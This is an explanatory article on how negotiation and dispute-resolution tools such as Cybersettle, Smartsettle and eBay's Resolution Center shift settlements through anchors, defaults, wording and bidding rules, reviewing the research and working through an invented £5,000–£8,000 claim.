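# How AI negotiation aids steer what people agree to

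## How a number, a default or a wording moves a negotiated agreement

Negotiation aids are programs that help people bargain over a price, a contract or the settlement of a dispute. Some early ones, in the late 1990s, took secret bids from both sides and declared a settlement when the bids met a stated rule. Others list possible outcomes or suggest a figure. Newer ones use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to advise a party, write an offer or propose terms to both sides at once. All of them can affect what people agree to, because the operator (whoever builds, configures or pays for the tool) has to choose the rule, the list, the figure and the words.

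An invented dispute shows how much room an operator has to move an agreement. A claimant would accept £5,000 or more, and the payer would pay up to £8,000. These limits are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept rather than walk away. The figures both would accept, from £5,000 to £8,000, form the settlement range, which negotiators often call the ZOPA (zone of possible agreement). If the parties don't agree on a figure in this range, the negotiation ends in impasse.

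An agreement also has a surplus, which is what it is worth to the parties beyond their reservation values. Here the surplus is £3,000 wherever they settle, and the settlement figure only changes how they share it. Settling at £5,500 gives the claimant £500 of the surplus and the payer £2,500, while settling at £7,500 reverses those shares.

If a claimant would accept £5,000 and the payer would go to £8,000, both prefer a settlement of either £5,500 or £7,500 to no deal. A tool that shifts the outcome from one figure to the other therefore moves £2,000 between them without making either sign something they would have refused. Probably neither would notice, because neither knows the other's limit and almost any figure in between can pass for what the case was worth. When such steering becomes improper is partly a legal question, and the legal tests are covered later. The psychological evidence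 on how it works is extensive but uneven.

### The pull of a number

An anchor is a figure seen early that pulls later estimates and offers towards itself. Psychologists have two main accounts of why.

The insufficient adjustment account goes back to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People start from the anchor, adjust away from it step by step and stop at the first figure that seems plausible, perhaps because going further takes effort. Suppose the payer thinks anything from £5,500 to £7,000 is a fair value for the claim. The payer would work down from a demand of £9,000 and stop near £7,000, but would work up from a figure of £4,000 and stop near £5,500, which is £1,500 lower even though the payer's beliefs about the claim are the same.

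According to Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler's selective accessibility account, a number prompts people to think of whatever would justify it. A demand for £9,000 makes the payer think of the photographs of the damage and the unanswered letters, while a demand for £4,000 brings to mind the missing receipts. The payer therefore has different parts of the same file in mind when picking a figure.

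Most of the evidence on anchors in bargaining concerns first offers. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) pooled 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. It gives most results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely outcomes spread within the groups), with a correction for small samples. Negotiators who made the first offer did better than those who waited, by g = 0.42. If settlements in disputes like the invented one had a standard deviation of £600, that advantage would be about £250.

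The size of the offer mattered more. First offers and final agreements correlated at r = 0.62 (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation), so they shared 38% of their variation, the square of r. This correlation could arise merely because stubborn people open high and concede slowly. The experiments that assigned people an opening offer avoid that problem, and in them ambitious openings beat moderate ones by g = 1.14. That figure depends on the gap the experimenters chose between the two openings, rising by about 0.045 for each extra percentage point.

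Studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, and correcting for this weakens the evidence that going first matters more than the evidence that the size of the opening offer does. Petrowsky and colleagues ran seven checks for this publication bias. Three put the corrected first-mover advantage close to zero (−0.03, 0.10 and −0.13), and one left it at 0.32. The benefit of an ambitious opening over a moderate one held up better, although two corrections reduced it to 0.56 and 0.32, and the margin of error for the 0.56 just includes zero. The correlation between the opening offer and the outcome stayed clearly positive under every correction.

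Ambitious first offers also led to more impasses (g = −0.42, where the minus sign marks a worse result for the person making the offer) and left recipients less satisfied (g = −0.40). The impasse result rests on only seven studies, fewer than the ten that Petrowsky and colleagues give as the minimum for their method, and all seven concerned a single issue. Its direction is hardly surprising, though, and more impasses can cancel out the gains from better deals. Suppose a modest opening always brings the claimant £6,500, and an ambitious one brings £7,000 if there is a deal. The claimant's share rises from £1,500 to £2,000, so the ambitious opening is better on average only if it ends in agreement more than three times in four. Figures for agreement value leave out impasses because there is no agreement to measure. In *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*, from Harvard's Program on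 Negotiation, the negotiation scholar Max Bazerman makes that objection to some of the older research and adds that people in studies may be keener to reach a deal than negotiators in the real world.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratories, classrooms and written scenarios (366 of the 374 effects), and the effect is strongest when people bargain only over price. The pooled effect on agreement value was 1.17 with a single issue, 0.35 with two and 0.71 with three or more. The effect is therefore weaker in more complicated negotiations, though it doesn't fall steadily with each added issue, and only five studies had exactly two issues. A dispute over a sum of money, like the invented one, is close to the case where the opening figure has the most influence. That figure should matter less if the parties must also agree on an apology, a payment date and a confidentiality clause.

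Petrowsky and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the simpler one, 1,052 people played the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant who could pay at most $25 million, against a seller whose replies followed a script. The seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. Each step up raised the buyer's last counteroffer by about half a standard deviation, even though the top three figures exceeded the buyer's limit. In a parallel experiment on the sale of a café, with several issues to negotiate and 1,069 other participants, each step raised the last counteroffer by 0.38 standard deviations.

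The buyers' reports of their own thinking fit neither account of anchoring well. Those who faced higher openings felt that they had adjusted more, thought less about the plant's advantages, saw the seller as more powerful, and were angrier. Questionnaires may be a poor way to measure anchoring. A buyer who answers a demand for $36 million with $24 million has come down by $12 million, and may well feel that this is a large adjustment, while still offering more than a buyer who heard $21 million. But only 11 of the 90 earlier studies had measured any mechanism, so the evidence for the effect is much stronger than the evidence for any explanation of it.

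Petrowsky and colleagues also excluded anchors that came from third parties, which rules out figures suggested by a program. Such a figure might influence people less than an opponent's demand, because a program has no power of its own to signal, or more, because the figure looks neutral and there is no obvious person to be angry with. One of the rival theories of anchoring holds that people follow a number because it carries information. A figure based on thousands of similar claims would carry a lot of information, so moving towards it may even be sensible. Records of real bargaining on eBay, which a later section examines, are closer to this case than laboratory experiments are.

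### Defaults

A default is the term that applies if a party changes nothing. On a settlement form, it might be a pre-ticked box for each side to pay its own costs, or a payment date already in the template.

Korobkin (1998), in *The Status Quo Bias and Contract Default Rules*, tested how defaults affect contract terms. In the study, 151 first-year law students at the University of Illinois advised a fictional courier firm, NextDay, on a contract with a company that sold gifts by catalogue. One clause would make NextDay liable either for all losses from a late or lost parcel or only for those it could reasonably have foreseen. The firm's accountants had estimated that full liability would very probably cost between nothing and $10 more per parcel. Two groups of students priced this same difference under opposite legal defaults. Those told that state law limited liability unless the contract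 said otherwise named the least NextDay should accept for giving up that protection, which averaged $6.96 a parcel. Those told that the law imposed full liability unless the contract said otherwise named the most NextDay should pay to avoid it, which averaged $4.46.

These prices are reservation values, so the default in this experiment moved the limits of the settlement range. An anchor can shift the point where people settle without changing that range. To work out the effect on agreements, Korobkin paired each student's answer with imaginary lawyers on the other side who had the same bias. Just under 30% of the pairs found a price at which to replace the clause, compared with the half or so expected if the default made no difference.

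A form contract can also set the default. Later that year Korobkin (1998), in *Inertia and Preference in Contract Negotiation*, gave new groups of students a trade association's form contract as the starting draft. Deleting the draft's clause would bring the opposite legal rule into force. The students favoured the draft, wanting $7.24 a parcel to delete a clause that helped NextDay but offering to pay only $4.08 to delete one that hurt it. In another version, about whether NextDay could escape liability when delivery became impossible, students favoured the current legal rule even though it had replaced its opposite only the year before, so familiarity does not explain the preference. They leaned towards whatever term would apply if nobody did anything. Korobkin attributes this to regret, because people expect to blame themselves more for a bad change than for a bad term they left alone.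 The practical advice that follows is to present one's own draft first, and an operator who supplies the template has done that before either party logs in.

An important weakness of these experiments is that nobody bargained. The students gave advice, and the other side existed only on paper. Korobkin describes an experiment that Stewart Schwab ran in 1988, in which teams of students did negotiate a labour agreement, including whether management could move work to non-union plants. When the default allowed relocation, 57.4% of teams agreed on a clause allowing it. When the default forbade relocation, 51.9% did, a gap that chance could easily produce. Perhaps bargaining against someone with the opposite interest erodes the default's advantage. Korobkin prefers the explanation that Schwab's students had nothing to regret, because they knew exactly how many points each clause would bring them.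 In Korobkin's own later test, the preference for inaction disappeared once the consequences were certain. Real disputes involve a lot of uncertainty about what a court would do, and on Korobkin's view defaults should hold best under such uncertainty. But both explanations fit Schwab's results, and deciding between them would take an experiment with live bargaining under uncertainty.

There is much more evidence on defaults outside negotiation. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people to compare opt-out choices with opt-in ones. The average effect was d = 0.68 (d is g without the correction for small samples). For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised its uptake by about 27 percentage points. The effect was clearly positive in 46 of the 58 datasets and unclear in ten, and in the other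 two the default backfired. Defaults worked better when people took them as a recommendation or as the existing state of affairs. People could easily take a ticked box on an official-looking dispute site as both. But most of the choices studied, such as joining a pension plan, don't involve an opponent who wants the other option.

Researchers dispute how far to trust averages like this one. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, re-analysed more than 400 effects of "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented, such as defaults. Correcting for unpublished results cut the average effect from 0.43 to 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and the evidence was inconclusive on whether any average effect remained. *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a reply on Replication Index,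 a blog about the reliability of research, accepts that these models give an average near zero but argues that this means little. The models assume that true effects are spread evenly around their average. Because 91% of the published results are positive, the models infer many unpublished negative ones. If most nudges have small effects and some have large ones, far fewer missing results would be needed to explain the same data. Even in Maier and colleagues' model, the effects in the expected direction average 0.26.

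The reply seems right on the narrower point that an average which includes cafeteria portions and electricity tariffs can't show what a pre-ticked box does to a settlement agreement. But the same argument weakens the enthusiasts' case, because the 27 points are also an average. Operators who want to know what a default does in a particular tool will have to measure its effect in that tool.

### Wording and the list of options

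Framing is how wording, order and the choice of listed options present the same decision. If a payer's maximum is £8,000 and the claimant's first figure was £5,000, the payer could read that £6,500 "saves £1,500 on your maximum" or that it "costs £1,500 more than the claimant's first figure", and both would be true.

An experiment by Edward McCaffery, Daniel Kahneman and Matthew Spitzer, which Korobkin reports, resembles the invented dispute. People playing jurors set damages for pain and suffering. Some considered what the injured person should have received beforehand to consent to the accident, and others considered what it would take afterwards to make the person whole. The first group awarded more. Jurors do not bargain, so this is evidence about how people value a claim, not how two sides settle one. But a claimant's reservation value depends on such a valuation, so a claimant may give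 a different figure if a form's question is "What would make this right?" rather than "What would you have wanted to be paid to go through this?"

Another of Korobkin's scenarios shows how hard it is to separate framing from defaults. Students chose between a clause under which each side pays its own lawyers and one under which the loser pays for both. The share who preferred that each side pay its own was 65% when the two clauses appeared side by side with no default, 59% when that clause was the default, and only 28% when "loser pays" was the default. The groups had only 17 or 18 people each, and American law students already know that each side normally pays its own lawyers, so the neutral version was probably not quite neutral. Still, a two-item menu and a ticked box are both ordinary screen layouts, and a designer might pick either without considering that it could affect who pays.

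### Where a tool can act

A tool can influence a negotiation through the bidding rule, the options it shows on the screen, the figure it suggests, the text it writes for the user, or the moves it makes on the user's behalf.

The bidding rule affects the settlement even without any psychological bias. Suppose the claimant secretly bids £6,000 and the payer £7,000. The case settles at £6,500 if the software splits the difference, and at £7,000 if it takes the payer's bid. People who know the rule will bid differently, which makes its effect harder to predict but does not remove it.

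On the screen, defaults and framing steer what people agree to. A menu of £5,500, £6,000 and £6,500 lies wholly inside the settlement range. So does a menu of £6,500, £7,000 and £7,500, though the two share only one figure. Whoever writes the menu also decides whether to include a box for "another amount" and how easy it is to find.

A figure suggested by an AI aid is the simplest kind of anchor, except that it comes from neither negotiator. The aid can show it to one party privately or to both at once, with or without reasons. If the selective accessibility account of anchoring is right, the reasons matter nearly as much as the number, because they supply the thoughts that the number would otherwise have to bring to mind.

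A tool that writes the message or makes the move can have all of these effects at once. When a language model drafts the payer's letter, it supplies the opening figure, the default terms and the wording, and the payer may send the letter unchanged.

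## Blind bidding: Cybersettle and Smartsettle

The early tools that compared secret bids used a procedure called blind bidding. In its simplest form, the software doesn't suggest figures or draft offers, so it affects an agreement only through the rule it applies to the bids. Cybersettle, an American company, put blind bidding online around 1998.

In an interview for Government Technology's *Virtual Arbitration*, Cybersettle co-founder Charles Brofman traced the idea to an insurance claim in 1995. Brofman, then a trial lawyer, and the opposing lawyer both knew roughly what the case was worth, but neither would name a figure first. Each wrote one down for a court clerk, who was to give a thumbs-up if the figures were within a few thousand dollars of each other and otherwise destroy the papers. The figures were within $1,000, and the lawyers split the difference.

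Gertner and Miller's *Settlement Escrows* (1994) had already proposed almost the same arrangement and explained why it might help. If a claimant openly asks for a moderate sum, the payer may conclude that the case is weak and offer less. Secret bids limit what the payer can learn, which reduces this risk without eliminating it. A payer who enters an absurdly low offer learns nothing when it fails, since any claimant would have rejected it. But when a serious offer fails, the payer learns that the claimant wants more and may have a stronger case than the payer thought.

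Secrecy also prevents one side's figure from anchoring the other's. New York City, which began using Cybersettle in 2004, valued this secrecy for that reason. Michael Aaronson, who ran the city's claims bureau, told Government Technology that the city had been reluctant to name its top figure before a lawsuit, because that figure would become the starting point if the claim went to court.

### Cybersettle's rules

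The law firm Pinsent Masons described how the service works. An insurer's claims handler enters three offers, each the most the insurer will pay in that round. The claimant's lawyer then enters three demands, each the least the client will take. The software compares the offers and demands round by round, and if an offer exceeds the corresponding demand, the case settles at the midpoint.

The company's patent, *Computerized dispute resolution system and method* (Burchetta and Brofman, 2005), sets out more complicated rules. An offer that equals or exceeds the demand settles the case at the demand, so the payer keeps the whole overlap. If the offer falls short of the demand by no more than an agreed percentage, such as 20% or 30%, the case settles at the midpoint. Bids that fail the percentage test can still settle if the gap is within a flat allowance, such as $5,000. Otherwise, the software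 normally deletes the bids and goes on to the next round.

Here is how the invented dispute might run under the 30% test alone. The claimant's reservation value is still £5,000 and the payer's £8,000.

| Round | Payer's offer | Claimant's demand | Lowest offer that would settle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £4,000 | £9,000 | £6,300 | No settlement |
| 2 | £5,000 | £8,000 | £5,600 | No settlement |
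| 3 | £6,000 | £6,500 | £4,550 | Settlement at £6,250 |

Under the procedure in the press reports, the same bids would have ended in impasse, because no offer reached the demand it was compared with. If the claimant's last demand had been £5,500, the case would have settled at £5,750 under the reported rule and £5,500 under the patent's.

For people who enter their true limits, the 30% tolerance lets near misses settle, but it can also bind them to terms they would have refused. If a claimant enters a true minimum of £5,000 and the payer offers £3,500, exactly 70% of the demand, the case settles at £4,250. Likewise, a payer who enters a true maximum of £8,000 could end up paying £9,714.

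Careful users can protect themselves by adjusting their bids. If the payer offers no more than £6,588 and the claimant demands no less than £5,882, no settlement can breach either side's limit. When both sides adjust this way, their bids pass the 70% test exactly when a settlement range exists, which is also when honest bids would cross with no tolerance. The tolerance therefore changes which bids informed users enter, but not whether those bids produce a settlement.

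Burchetta and Brofman provided for a calculator to deal with this. An insurer that enters $70,000 can see that it might have to pay $85,000, because a demand of $100,000 would still settle the case. A calculator for claimants is optional. In the preferred design, the conditions vary by insurer, and the claimant's side accepts them when it joins.

If all three rounds fail, the parties may get a "power round", an extra round under rules fixed in advance. In one version the software keeps the payer's last offer and lets the claimant make a fourth demand. In others it widens the tolerance, or reruns the old bids under looser conditions. A party can also get the extra round by agreeing to a less favourable settlement. Suppose the claimant in the invented dispute had stopped at £9,000 against the payer's £6,000, then got a power round this way and came down to £7,000. The midpoint is £6,500. If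 the claimant gives up half the distance from the offer to the midpoint, as in one of the patent's examples, £250 is deducted and the claimant receives £6,250.

Besides comparing bids, an operator could give a bonus to whichever side brought the case to the system first. It could also use a "facilitator", human or automatic, to send encouraging messages between rounds. In the patent's example, a claimant who hopes for $200,000 learns before bidding that similar claims settled for $38,000 to $55,000. That message is an anchor, and it may also be good information. Its effect would depend on which past claims the operator counted as similar.

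A patent describes what its owners might do, so we can't tell from it which of these options customers encountered. It does indicate what the inventors thought would sell. Burchetta and Brofman listed as a benefit for defendants that a claimant may not know what the claim is worth and may therefore settle for much less than a court or conventional negotiation would have produced.

### What splitting the difference does to the bids

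Under a midpoint rule, a party who bids honestly gives money away. If the payer offers £8,000 and the claimant demands £5,000, they settle at £6,500. Had the payer offered £6,000, they would have settled at £5,500. Every pound off the offer saves the payer 50p, as long as the offer still covers the demand. The claimant has the same reason to ask for more.

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, worked out how far this shading should go when each side knows its own limit but can only guess at the other's. Their solution is an equilibrium, meaning a pair of bidding strategies in which neither side could do better by changing its own. Take a single round in which each side's limit could be any figure from £0 to £10,000, with all figures equally likely. One equilibrium is:

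- payer's offer = two thirds of the payer's limit + £833
- claimant's demand = two thirds of the claimant's limit + £2,500

The payer's side of this is easy to check. Suppose the payer considers adding £1 to the offer. The extra pound brings in the few claimants whose demands lie just above the old offer, and each of those deals is worth the payer's limit minus the offer. It also adds 50p to the price of every deal that would have happened anyway. Claimants who follow their formula never demand less than £2,500, so the number of those other deals grows in proportion to the distance between £2,500 and the offer. The best offer is the one at which gain and cost balance:

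limit − offer = ½ × (offer − £2,500)

With a limit of £8,000, the offer comes to £6,167, and both sides of the equation equal £1,833.

In the invented dispute, the claimant demands £5,833 and the payer offers £6,167, so they settle at £6,000. If the payer's limit is lowered to £7,000, the offer drops to £5,500, below the demand, and the negotiation ends in impasse even though any figure from £5,000 to £7,000 would have suited both. With these strategies, a case settles only if the settlement range is at least £2,500 wide.

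Because of that threshold, only 56% of the pairs with some settlement range reach agreement. The pairs as a group still obtain 84% of the available surplus, because those that fail to agree have the least to gain. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can secure every worthwhile deal in this setting unless an outsider subsidises it (recounted in Parco and Murphy, 2012, *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*).

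These formulas are a benchmark rather than a forecast, partly because the game has infinitely many other equilibria. If each side expects the other to bid either £6,000 or an unacceptable amount, then £6,000 is the best bid for anyone willing to settle at that price. Displaying a range of past settlements could create such an expectation, which would let the operator influence the price without changing the midpoint rule.

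Gertner and Miller stress that lawsuits also differ from Chatterjee and Samuelson's model, in which each side has its own reasons for its limit, as a buyer and a seller of a used car might. In a lawsuit, both limits depend on what a court would award, so evidence about one side's limit should change the other's.

People do shade their bids in the laboratory, as predicted, but they also do it when they have nothing to gain. Parco and Murphy had 40 students bargain in 50 rounds of sealed bids, with a bonus for agreement large enough to make honest bidding the best strategy. The instructions said plainly that a student's own bid could affect their earnings only by determining whether there was a deal, yet the students kept shading their bids. Even if an operator adopts a rule that removes the reason to shade, people will probably keep doing it.

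### Three rounds and a payer who comes back

In the one-round model, the fear of losing the deal keeps people from shading their bids further. Extra rounds weaken that fear, because a party may as well try an aggressive bid first and save the reasonable one for later. For this reason, Gertner and Miller recommended a single attempt unless the parties were going to learn something new before the next one.

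Cybersettle gave its users three attempts and then let them start again. Aaronson told Government Technology that users could have unlimited further rounds and that New York often used them. Pinsent Masons reported that a $12.5 million product liability case settled in under 24 hours, on its third submission. But if another set of rounds is always available, parties risk little by experimenting with their early bids.

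Matching the bids by round makes this worse. In the table above, a £6,500 demand in round one would have been matched with the payer's £4,000 offer and produced no settlement. The same demand in round three produces one. Each side therefore does best to make a realistic bid when it expects the other to do so, which is usually in the last round.

A repeat player such as an insurer has a further advantage because it can learn how claimants bid. When a case settles at the midpoint, each side can work out the other's figure. If the payer offered £6,167 and the case settled at £6,000, the demand was £5,833. After a few hundred cases, the insurer has a good idea of what claimants typically demand. The claimant has only one case and learns the insurer's figure after it has settled.

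Suppose the insurer has learned that claimants without lawyers enter their true minimum, and suppose as before that those minimums are evenly spread from £0 to £10,000. The insurer's best offer is then two thirds of its limit, which is £5,333 in the invented dispute. The case settles at £5,167, so the claimant gets £167 of the £3,000 surplus, compared with £1,000 in equilibrium, even though the software applied the same rules to both sides.

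Nobody has published evidence that insurers did this, but the conditions for it existed. PropertyCasualty360 (2007) reported that a new release of Cybersettle let insurers' claims handlers settle small claims directly with claimants who had no lawyer. Brofman presented this as help for people whose claims were too small to interest a lawyer. It may have helped them, but they would also have been the least likely to know about bid shading.

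### Smartsettle ONE

Smartsettle ONE, made by iCan Systems of British Columbia, is a blind-bidding tool designed to reward early concessions. Its designers describe it in *Resolving Insurance Claims with Smartsettle ONE* (Thiessen and Holt, 2017). The parties first agree on a settlement document that is complete except for the amount, and on a range for that amount. Each then sees a slider with two flags, a green one for a bid the other side can see and a yellow one for a secret bid. At the end of each bidding session, the software checks whether the secret bids overlap. From the second session on, either party may declare the current session the last.

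When the bids overlap, the tool does not split the difference. It calculates:

settlement = (claimant's last move × claimant's final bid + payer's last move × payer's final bid) ÷ (sum of the two last moves)

A "move" is how far a party shifted its secret bid in the last session. Large moves bring the settlement closer to the bid of the party who made them, which is bad for that party. In Thiessen and Holt's example, the claimant's secret bids are $55,000 and then $48,000, a move of $7,000. The insurer bids $40,000 and then $54,000, a move of $14,000. The settlement is $52,000 instead of the midpoint of $51,000, which gives the claimant two thirds of the $6,000 overlap.

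In the invented dispute, suppose the claimant goes from £6,500 to £6,000 while the payer jumps from £4,500 to £7,000. The formula gives £6,833, so the payer's slow start means paying £333 more than the £6,500 midpoint. The formula also makes the other side's bid hard to work out, because the result depends on both the opponent's final bid and the size of the opponent's last move.

The reward does give people a reason to be realistic sooner, but it has a drawback that the makers do not discuss. Once a party has held back, a generous final move costs it more under the formula than under a midpoint rule. In Thiessen and Holt's example, raising the insurer's last bid from $48,000 to $54,000 raises the settlement by $4,000, compared with $3,000 if the parties split the difference. An insurer that has started low therefore has more reason to stay low in the last session, when a deal is most at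 risk. The formula also treats a claimant who opened reasonably the same as one who opened high and then refused to budge, since both make small last moves.

Only data can show whether more cases settle on balance. Thiessen and Holt say research has shown that people hold back more when they expect an even split, but they cite no studies. Chatterjee and Samuelson's model does predict that people hold back under an even split, but it makes no prediction for Smartsettle's formula.

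If a gap remains, an "automatic deal closer" prompts each party to say how much further it would move. If the secret bids are $45,000 and $55,000 and each side agrees to move another $5,000, they settle at $50,000. Parties who expect this question can hold back $5,000 for it. Thiessen and Holt also describe a last resort, then in development, in which three neutral experts each name a fair figure. The software takes the middle figure and sets the settlement halfway between it and whichever party's bid is closer.

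The bigger difference is that Smartsettle is designed to change how people bid by coaching them. Cybersettle's software only reported whether a round had succeeded, unless a customer used the optional facilitation. *Online Collaboration Algorithms for Small Claims* (Thiessen and Holt, 2019) says that Smartsettle users can practise against an automated opponent and receive emails when it is their turn. Graham Ross, an English lawyer and mediator who has promoted the tool, told Law360 that it monitors both sides' bidding and encourages them to move their secret bids.

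Encouraging bidders to move their bids encourages them to concede, which favours whichever side responds less. An insurer may have this advantage because it can automate its bids. In Thiessen and Holt's example, a glowing icon shows the claimant that the insurer is online, though a robot may be bidding on its behalf. The makers also tell insurers that the tool offers a chance to settle claims for less than in the past. A claimant who settles for less might still be better off after saving on legal fees and avoiding months of waiting.

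An insurer can also lower a secret offer without the claimant finding out. In Infolaw's *Smart settlement*, Ross recommends that insurers make a high secret offer early, while legal costs are low, and reduce it later if it does not produce a settlement. In the invented dispute, a claimant holding out for £7,200 might miss a secret offer of £7,000 in the first month and settle for £6,000 in the sixth, losing £1,000 by waiting. If the offer had been open, the claimant could have chosen whether to accept the £7,000.

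Smartsettle Infinity, the company's tool for disputes with many issues, suggests packages of terms to the parties. As Ross explains in Infolaw, it also lets a party send its own package disguised as one of the system's suggestions. This is meant to stop people rejecting a good idea because it came from their opponent. But it misleads a party who trusts the package because it looks neutral, and who might have checked it if they had known who proposed it.

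### An English small claim

In February 2019 two parties used Smartsettle ONE to settle a dispute in the online money claims service for England and Wales. The claimant, a teacher, was suing over unpaid fees for a counselling course, with about £2,000 at stake. The case had been in the court process for three months, and telephone mediation had failed. Neither side had a lawyer. After a brief explanation and one practice round, they settled within an hour of starting to use the tool.

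This account comes from Ross, who set up the tool for the parties. The Law Gazette reported it as Ross's claim, and Thiessen and Holt repeat it, also relying on Ross. Ross offers Smartsettle to other mediators for trial or licence, and had known its designer, Ernest Thiessen, for several years. The account may still be true, and in Infolaw Ross quotes the claimant as delighted with the speed and happy with the figure.

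The figure and the bids are not public, so we can't tell how the formula divided the surplus. It is also unclear whether the formula mattered. By then the parties had already exchanged offers, been through mediation and waited three months, and the claimant had asked Ross to set up one more attempt. A midpoint rule or a telephone call might have settled the case just as fast. The Law Gazette reported that the court service had received more than 43,000 claims by that month, so one success is also weak evidence of how often the tool would work.

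### The settlement figures

Cybersettle has a much longer record, nearly all of it reported by the company or its customers. Brofman told Government Technology that the service had settled more than 90,000 transactions worth $600 million, an average of less than $7,000 each. About 60% of the cases that entered the system settled within 60 days. Claims Journal (2004) reported the company's estimate that faster settlement had saved its insurance and city clients $70 million. It also reported that lawyers took part in almost half of the online offers the other side initiated.

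New York City's figures come closest to a comparison. In about 90 days, its pilot produced 200 settlements averaging a little over $11,000, while claims of the same types that went to litigation averaged about $27,500. Aaronson called the difference, some $16,000 a claim, a saving, but some of it surely reflects which cases settled. Claims that both sides are willing to close early are likely to be smaller and simpler than those that go to court, even within the same category. If the two groups were alike, much of the city's saving would have come from injured people accepting less.

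Blind bidding also may not have produced all of these settlements. A lawyer who handled many claims against the city told the law blog Indisputably that the real negotiation took place beforehand (*Cybersettle and the Value of Online Dispute Resolution*). The lawyer and the city's claims handler agreed on a figure, and then both typed it in. The software returned the same figure, which the claims handler could point to if anyone later questioned the payment. This is one lawyer's experience of small claims in one city, but when both sides entered the same bid, the midpoint rule had no effect on the settlement.

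The general idea of secret bids has better evidence behind it. *Settlement escrows* (Babcock and Landeo, 2004) reports a laboratory experiment, based on Gertner and Miller's model, in which parties settled significantly more often when they could use an escrow. This supports the claim that secrecy helps people agree when one side knows more than the other. The experiment didn't test Cybersettle's tolerances and repeated rounds, or Smartsettle's formula.

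Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, explains that researchers study bargaining rules in the laboratory because outsiders can sometimes see how a lawsuit ended but rarely see the bargaining, so they can't separate the effect of a rule from everything else that shaped the result. A blind-bidding company is unusually well placed to measure that effect because it holds every bid. It could assign cases at random to a midpoint rule or a reward formula, then compare how many settled and at what figures. Neither company appears to have published such a trial, so the size of these tools' effect on real settlements is unknown.

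Blind bidding spread beyond insurers and city governments. *Computers step in for lawyers at GE* (Sanchez, 2011) reported that General Electric's oil and gas division was using a version with three secret figures for disputes under $65,000 in Italy. It is harder to tell how much blind bidding is used now. An undated profile from the IT History Society describes Cybersettle as a settlement and payment platform for insurance, healthcare and the public sector, but there is no clear recent sign that it still takes bids. Software Finder, a product directory, lists Smartsettle without any user reviews. CodeX's *BidSettle*, an entry in Stanford's index of legal technology, listed a similar Canadian service as active in July 2026. ADR Forum, a dispute resolution provider, now sells blind bidding as one option on a platform that also handles open negotiation and help from a neutral person (*Online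 dispute resolution*).

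## eBay's dispute resolution flow

Blind bidding deals only with the amount, but when an online purchase goes wrong, the buyer and seller usually have to settle other things first, such as what happened and whether the buyer wants a refund or still wants the item. From 2003 eBay built a system, later named the Resolution Center, that took people through these questions with menus, ready-made messages and deadlines. This system influenced agreements mostly through framing, whereas Cybersettle used a formula.

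Much of what outsiders know about the design comes from Colin Rule, whom eBay hired in 2003 as its first full-time dispute resolution employee and who later co-founded a dispute resolution company. In *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System*, Rule (2017) reported more than 60 million disputes a year, from about 1% of purchases, with an average of $100 at stake. The figures are from the 2010s, and the average comes from internal data from March 2010. Even 1,000 skilled mediators could not have kept up, so software had to handle nearly all the disputes.

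### One complaint, from menu to decision

Suppose a buyer pays $100 for a camera that doesn't arrive. After three or four days the buyer starts to worry, and eBay explains that parcels from the seller's area take seven days on average. If the camera still doesn't come, the buyer opens a case and chooses from menus. Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel (2014), in *eBay's De Facto Low Value High Volume Resolution Process*, explain that the buyer first chooses between reporting an item that never arrived and one that didn't match its description. Further questions narrow down the problem and screen out claims that eBay's guarantee doesn't cover. The buyer also names a preferred resolution. Software then writes the opening message, and the seller replies.

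If the buyer and seller haven't agreed after three business days, the buyer can ask eBay to decide whether to refund the price and original shipping, and eBay does so within 48 hours. Rule calls this process a staircase. Either side can move the case up a step without the other's consent, because a seller who already has the money may gain by stalling.

As the last step, eBay decides the case if the buyer and seller fail to agree, and the decision they expect also influences cases that settle earlier. It largely sets their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept. A buyer who expects a full refund has little reason to accept $60 for a missing camera, and a seller who expects the same decision has little reason to refuse one. eBay could therefore change what people settle for by changing how it decides cases, without altering the screens on which they negotiate.

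Software resolved about 90% of the disputes without eBay's staff, according to a book Rule co-wrote, cited in *e-Nudging Justice* (Sela, 2019). A dispute could be resolved without the buyer and seller reaching an agreement. Del Duca and colleagues report that tens of millions of the cases each year were sellers' complaints about unpaid auction bids. Those cases could end with a penalty for the buyer.

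### The words on the screen

When Rule arrived at eBay, a buyer whose parcel was missing could only file a "fraud alert", which accused the seller before anyone knew what had happened. Rule's team renamed the complaint "Item Not Received". The new name allows for a parcel lost in the post or a slow seller, so the seller can offer a replacement or ask for a few more days without having to answer an accusation first. Rule reports that people in eBay's discussion forums soon adopted the new terms. But a buyer who has been defrauded now files the same complaint as one whose parcel is late, although eBay had a separate team to investigate fraud. A marketplace also has its own reasons to keep the word "fraud" off its pages.

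The team also debated the word "dispute". People who tried early versions found it too negative, and some of Rule's colleagues preferred "report a problem". Rule wanted to keep "dispute", partly because it made the buyer and seller responsible for finding a resolution. But that wording also leaves out eBay, which sets the fees, regulates the listings and decides which ones to promote.

The message about delivery times affects whether the buyer opens a dispute at all. The seven-day average is useful to someone who has waited four days, and it probably prevents many pointless complaints. But it doesn't show whether this seller has posted this camera, and a fraud victim would find it just as reassuring. The harm is small if the buyer still has plenty of time to complain. Del Duca and colleagues report that buyers had 30 days from the actual or estimated delivery date.

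Once a case was open, eBay's software wrote the buyer's first message from menu choices, describing the problem without threats or insults. Buyers had no open text box because eBay had found from its records that conversations that began with a hostile message usually stayed hostile, and buyers are usually the angry party. This also kept buyers from setting an anchor by demanding $150 for a $100 camera, or from opening with a threat to leave a bad review.

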